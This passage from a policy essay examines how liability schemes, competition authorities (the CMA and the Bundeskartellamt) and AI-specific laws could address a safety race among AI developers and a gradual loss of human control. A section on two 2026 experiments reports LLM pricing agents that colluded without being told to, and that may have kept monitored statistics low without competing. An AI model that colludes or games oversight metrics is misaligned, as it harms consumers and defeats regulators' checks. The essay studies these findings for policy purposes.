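The proposal still depends on a court first holding a particular company liable. Friedman concedes that if this rarely happens, the scheme "loses its bite". It would do little about the five-firm race. If the court found that no firm had caused the harm, there would be no unpaid damages to share. If it held all five liable and they couldn't pay, no other firm in the group could cover the shortfall. A slow loss of human influence would probably never lead to a court judgment.

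Friedman's method of dividing the bill is also less fair than it sounds. Each company would pay according to its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly reflect how big the company is. A company that doubled its safety testing would still owe the same share of the bill for a rival's disaster. The formula could include the results of safety audits, but someone would then have to judge how careful each company was, and Friedman wants to rely less on slow and poorly informed regulators.

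The effect also depends on when the other companies must start paying. In the simplest version, they pay only after the company at fault has used up everything it has. Friedman worries that this could bankrupt a company whose safety research the world needs, or let a less scrupulous competitor buy its technology. The law could instead make the others contribute once damages passed a fixed sum. But if the firm in the example had to pay only the first 10, its expected loss would fall from 2 to 1, and it would have even less reason to be careful. Friedman would limit this effect by treating the rivals' money as a loan that the firm must repay. Friedman also argues that companies will watch their rivals more closely if they expect them to become more reckless. The rivals in the example would have more reason to watch the firm, since their expected loss would rise from 8 to 9, but the argument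 holds only if they can organise themselves to act on it.

Close monitoring could also give companies information that would help them avoid competing. To judge a rival's risks, a company might want to know what the rival is training, how much computing power it has and when it plans to release its next model. Friedman thinks that genuine cooperation on safety would probably be lawful, but suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law to remove any doubt. To limit how much the companies learn about each other, the mutual fund could hire an independent auditor to inspect each company and tell the others only whether it had met the standard. The companies could also use the fund to keep out newcomers by setting standards that only a large developer could afford. Preventing this would require someone other than the established companies to set the standard.

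## Rules that change a market without finding fault

A government could set the safety standard for every developer without first having to show that any of them had done wrong. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made an influential argument for dealing with some harms this way.

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of clothing factories. Most of the workers are women and girls, some as young as 13, and in busy seasons they work up to 16 hours a day. The shops that sell the clothes rarely own the factories. An American chain orders shirts from an importer, which passes the order to an exporter abroad. The exporter hires a contractor, which divides the work among small factories and people sewing at home. A factory owner will say that if he paid workers more, he would lose the order to a cheaper rival, and this is often plausible.

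Young argues that blame suits wrongs that depart from normal conduct. After a robbery or an oil spill, people look for whoever departed from it. In the clothing trade, normal conduct itself causes the harm, so it has to change. Young would still punish managers who break labour law or hire thugs to beat workers. But punishing them leaves the pressure to cut costs in place, and for every factory that shuts down, two more are likely to open.

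Young therefore proposes a shared duty to change the process in future, which falls on everyone whose actions contribute to it, including shoppers and the workers themselves. Nobody can change a whole industry alone, so they must act together, often through the state. *Responsibility for Justice*, which she left unfinished when she died in 2006, bases each person's share of the duty on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others.

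The obvious objection is that people tend to neglect a duty everyone owes. Thompson writes that "if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about it". Christian Barry and Luara Ferracioli, in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, ask what happens in 20 years to people who ignored their duty. If Young disregards their failure, they had little reason to act. If she holds it against them, she has returned to something close to blame.

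Barry and Ferracioli also think that Young gave up on liability too quickly, because she assumed it requires a but-for cause, which the NESS test shows is wrong. However, they would hold liable anyone who helps sustain unjust rules and could learn about and support reforms without much sacrifice. That may be a fair account of what people owe one another, but a court that applied it would have millions of defendants.

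Young's own example contains a better answer to the objection. A state that enforces minimum labour standards lets a decent employer raise wages without fear that a less scrupulous competitor will undercut it. Shoppers and voters still have to press for the law, but once it exists, a particular agency has to enforce it and each factory has to obey it. A law requiring full testing would work the same way for the five AI firms. Hurrying is normal in their industry, and a firm that wants to test fully needs to know that the others must do so too.

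### Britain's market investigations

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can change how a market works without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The process starts when the CMA has reasonable grounds to suspect that some feature of a market is harming competition. Independent panel members then decide whether any feature, or combination of features, "prevents, restricts or distorts competition". A feature may be the number of sellers, something the sellers do or the way customers shop.

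If the group finds such a feature, it chooses remedies, and the CMA has six months to make binding orders or accept formal promises. A company that disobeys an order is easy to catch, because the order states what it had to do. The legal test doesn't mention agreement or intent, so it could cover two petrol stations that keep their prices high by watching each other's signs.

The remedies can be drastic. In 2009 the CMA's predecessor ordered BAA, which owned London's three largest airports, to sell two of them and one of its Scottish airports. BAA hadn't broken competition law. The government had privatised the airports as a single company, and the investigators thought separate owners would compete harder. This resembles the remedy Donald Turner preferred for industries with few sellers. BAA challenged the decision in court and sold the last of the three airports in 2013.

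A recent investigation into vets led to milder remedies. On 24 March 2026 the CMA published the group's conclusion that competition was not working properly in ordinary veterinary care for pets or in outsourced out-of-hours services. Improve International's *SPVS responds to CMA final remedies for veterinary sector* lists the remedies, which include clear prices, written estimates, itemised bills and disclosure of who owns each practice. On 20 August the CMA ordered veterinary businesses to pay a levy to their professional body, which must carry out some of the reforms, according to the CMA's *Veterinary services for household pets*.

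It is too early to know whether pet owners will pay less. The CMA began looking at the market in September 2023, and most of the remedies take effect three to 12 months after the final orders (CMA, 2026). The whole process will have taken about four years, a long time in AI development.

### Germany's section 32f

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has had a similar power since 2023, under section 32f of the national competition act. It must first conduct a sector inquiry, a broad study of how an industry works, and then establish "a significant and continuing malfunctioning of competition" (Bundeskartellamt 2025). It can then order remedies, but only against companies whose behaviour contributed significantly to the problem. That behaviour can be lawful, because the power depends on a disruption of competition and not on a breach of any rule (Konrad 2025, *Put the pedal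 to the metal*).

The first case concerned the wholesale fuel trade. In February 2025 the Bundeskartellamt's *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025) warned of risks from price assessments, the estimates of current market prices that specialist agencies publish. The authority opened a section 32f case two weeks later and asked two of the agencies, Argus Media and S&P Global, for information. The Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf blocked the requests. By the end of April 2026 the authority had halted the case and appealed, according to MLex's *German watchdog stalls fuel investigation after court ruling* (2026), and the new power had led to no remedies.

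### Power over companies that broke no law

Business groups dislike these powers because a company can't predict what will lead to an order. It can obey every rule and still have to change its contracts or sell part of its business. In March 2026 the German government proposed dropping the condition that a company's behaviour must have contributed to the problem. In *Tightening of § 32 f GWB*, the country's chambers of commerce (DIHK) called the draft "highly problematic" and argued that only the legislature should have such a general power to intervene.

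This objection has some force. Words like "malfunctioning" leave officials a lot of discretion, and an owner who has to sell an airport may not care that the order isn't a punishment. But an order applies only to future conduct, so the company at least learns what it must do before anyone can penalise it for not complying. It can also challenge the order in court, and the German case shows that judges restrain the authority.

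Political pressure is a more worrying problem. After fuel prices rose in 2026, the German government presented new competition rules on 17 March, and they were in force by 1 April (Steptoe, *Fuel Prices and Competition Law*). Ministers under that kind of pressure may aim a flexible power at whichever industry is unpopular. Political pressure can also favour business. British ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, and in January 2025 they replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's British business. An authority with power over AI developers would face both kinds of pressure, and the developers would know far more than its staff about what they were building.

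Neither law, as written, could deal with the AI race, because both treat too little competition as the problem, and the five firms are competing as hard as they can. A legislature could keep the procedure but change the test, so that an authority asked whether a feature of a market puts the public in serious danger. The authority might find that competition over release dates leads developers to skip tests, and order all five to complete them. It wouldn't have to decide which firm started the race or whether any of them was careless.

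### When to regulate and when to sue

The economist Steven Shavell compared regulation with liability in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability has the advantage when companies know more than officials about their risks and the cost of reducing them, because each company can choose the precautions that suit it. It is also cheaper to run, since courts act only when somebody gets hurt. Regulation has the advantage when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is spread across many people, takes decades to appear or has too many possible sources.

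Even a rich company may skip a precaution if it has a good chance of escaping a lawsuit. Suppose the firm that could spend 5 to remove a 10% chance of a harm of 100 had enough money to pay for the harm. If victims won only one time in four, the firm's expected bill would be 2.5 instead of 10, so it would still save money by not taking the precaution. A rule that requires the precaution avoids this problem if inspectors enforce it.

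By Shavell's reasoning, courts can deal with much of the harm from an AI agent that deletes a hospital's records. Regulation is better suited to catastrophes that would bankrupt the developer, and to a gradual loss of human influence, over which nobody could sue. But officials also know much less than the companies about these risks. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025. It paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000 a year, while comparable staff in the European offices of leading AI companies could earn $241,000 to $422,000. Shavell thought that the best policy often combines liability and regulation, and here a regulator could at least require developers to disclose what they know.

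### Two experiments with AI agents

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether rules can change a market of AI agents that nobody told to collude. In one, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents ran competing firms that made the same two products. The agents could compete in both products, or each could take one and leave the other to its rival. They couldn't send each other messages.

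The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, using six combinations of models. With no rules against collusion, 45 of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion, meaning the firms had divided the market far more sharply than ordinary competition would explain. When the instructions included a written ban on colluding, 40 of the 90 runs did. The ban's effect varied between models, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it.

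Under the last set of rules, a simple program checked the published production figures for signs that the firms were dividing the market. It first issued a warning. If the signs continued, it took 35% of a firm's profit for the round, then 75%, then all of it, and it could also suspend the firm. A firm that went back to competing could regain good standing. The agents received notice of their status every round. Only five of the 90 runs (5.6%) ended in severe collusion.

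This is a large effect, but the program based its fines on much the same statistics that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the agents may have learned to keep those figures low without competing much harder. Total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests more competition, although fines account for some of the drop. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms might learn to exploit fixed thresholds. The threat of a fine was not enough by itself, since the program had to warn or punish a firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

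Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, let two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds, following an experiment by Fish and colleagues. One version of the instructions stressed protecting profits, and the other mentioned that undercutting a rival brings in customers. Garra then tried a written warning that someone was monitoring the market, a penalty modelled on damages, and a new competitor. The penalty grew with the overcharge and with the chance that an authority would notice. The new competitor set its prices at random around the old competitive level. The table gives the average prices in the last 50 rounds.

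| Rule | Price when told to protect profits | Price when told that undercutting works | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Written warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Damages-style penalty | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| New competitor | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The penalty removed most of the overcharge by the agents told to protect profits, and the warning removed a little over half. Garra didn't tell the agents how the penalty worked, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they had recognised a regulator. They apparently just responded to lower profits. The agents in the other group were already pricing below the competitive level, so they had no overcharge to remove.

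The new competitor lowered prices the most, but a third seller changes the market, so its row has a different competitive price. A regulator also can't create a competitor as easily as an experimenter can. Garra used one model and only seven runs for each combination of rule and instructions, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Both experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that AI agents told to make money don't reliably obey a written request to compete, and that they respond better when colluding costs them money. The results suggest that adding a sentence to a prompt may not be enough for a company to meet its legal duties.

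The experiments are much weaker evidence about whole societies. Each had two AI firms, and the experimenters could calculate exactly how a competitive market would behave. Nobody can calculate the right amount of human influence over an economy, and firms that disliked the rules would lobby to change them. The experiments' enforcement programs also had all the data they needed, were free of political control and never had a decision overturned on appeal, whereas the Bundeskartellamt couldn't get its questions answered.

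### Laws that bind each developer

Laws written for AI already impose duties before any harm occurs. The EU's *AI Act* (2024) puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Regulators presume this risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These companies must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

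The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to society as a whole, which seems broad enough to cover an unplanned loss of control, but each company assesses only its own model. The code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control as a risk, which it defines as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that people could still control in these ways would not pose that risk, however much work they handed over to it.

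Gardhouse and colleagues find a many-hands problem even in the harms the Act addresses. The Act divides duties among the company that makes a model, the company that builds a product from it and the organisation that uses the product. The hospital would have to supervise the agent using whatever information the two companies chose to pass on. Another company might supply the software tool through which the agent deleted the files, and toolmakers generally fall outside the Act's main categories.

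When agents from different companies deal with one another, no company can see the whole system. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office start by pooling the information companies already have to provide. This is sensible because a regulator that examines companies one at a time cannot notice dangers that arise between them.

American states have concentrated on the largest developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's will require similar plans from 1 January 2027 and reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An Illinois law takes effect the same day and will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).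 Gardhouse and colleagues think focusing on the developer avoids some of the difficulty of classifying models but may miss capable agents from smaller companies.

These duties are much easier to enforce than a claim for damages, and they make it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by blaming its system. But they are designed for events that stand out from normal business, so Young's point about baselines applies to them almost exactly. California, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a thousand offices replace their staff with reliable software, there is no incident to report.

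### Limiting the total

The EU and state laws regulate how each developer behaves, but none of them limits how many advanced models developers build or how much work people give those models. Similarly, a speed limit makes each journey safer but doesn't limit how many journeys people make.

For some harms, regulating each firm separately is enough. If all five AI firms must test fully, none hurries and the public is safe. The rule is slightly wasteful, because two firms could have hurried without causing harm. A regulator could instead sell two permits to hurry, which would let the firms earn 8 more between them. But if the regulator had misjudged the threshold and two hurried releases were enough to cause the harm, the public would lose 100. The permits make sense only if the chance of that mistake is below 8%, so when nobody knows the threshold, the testing rule is probably better.

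Limits on individual firms can fail when new firms open. In the lake example, a limit of 6 units for each of five firms keeps total pollution at the best level of 30, but if three more firms open and obey the same limit, the total rises to 48. A regulator that issues 30 tradable permits, one for each unit of pollution, keeps the total at 30 however many firms open. The United States has used permits of this kind since 1995 to limit sulphur dioxide from power stations. Ambient taxes and the trading halts introduced after the flash crash also depend on the state of the whole lake or market.

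An unplanned loss of control is more like the growing number of polluters than the skipped tests. Even if every bank, hospital and ministry that used an AI system tested it thoroughly and kept a person who could overrule it, human influence could still shrink as more organisations did the same. Testing can prevent a faulty release, but it doesn't reduce the number of decisions people hand over to AI.

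A limit on the total requires something measurable, and computing power is the most obvious candidate because large AI systems need specialised chips that a government can track. A country could cap the total computing power its developers use for training and auction permits. If it gave the permits to existing developers instead, it would protect them from newcomers. Developers might also move their training to a country without a cap, or learn to build stronger models with the same number of chips. Even a cap that worked would only slow the arrival of better models, and people could keep handing over work to the models they already had.

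A legislature could address that more directly by reserving certain decisions, such as criminal sentences or the use of military force, for people. If every court must leave sentencing to a human judge, AI can't take over sentencing, no matter how many courts buy it for other work. The legislature wouldn't have to measure human influence across the whole economy. But the rule works only if judges actually make the decisions, and they may stop paying attention when a machine is nearly always right, as the Uber safety driver did.
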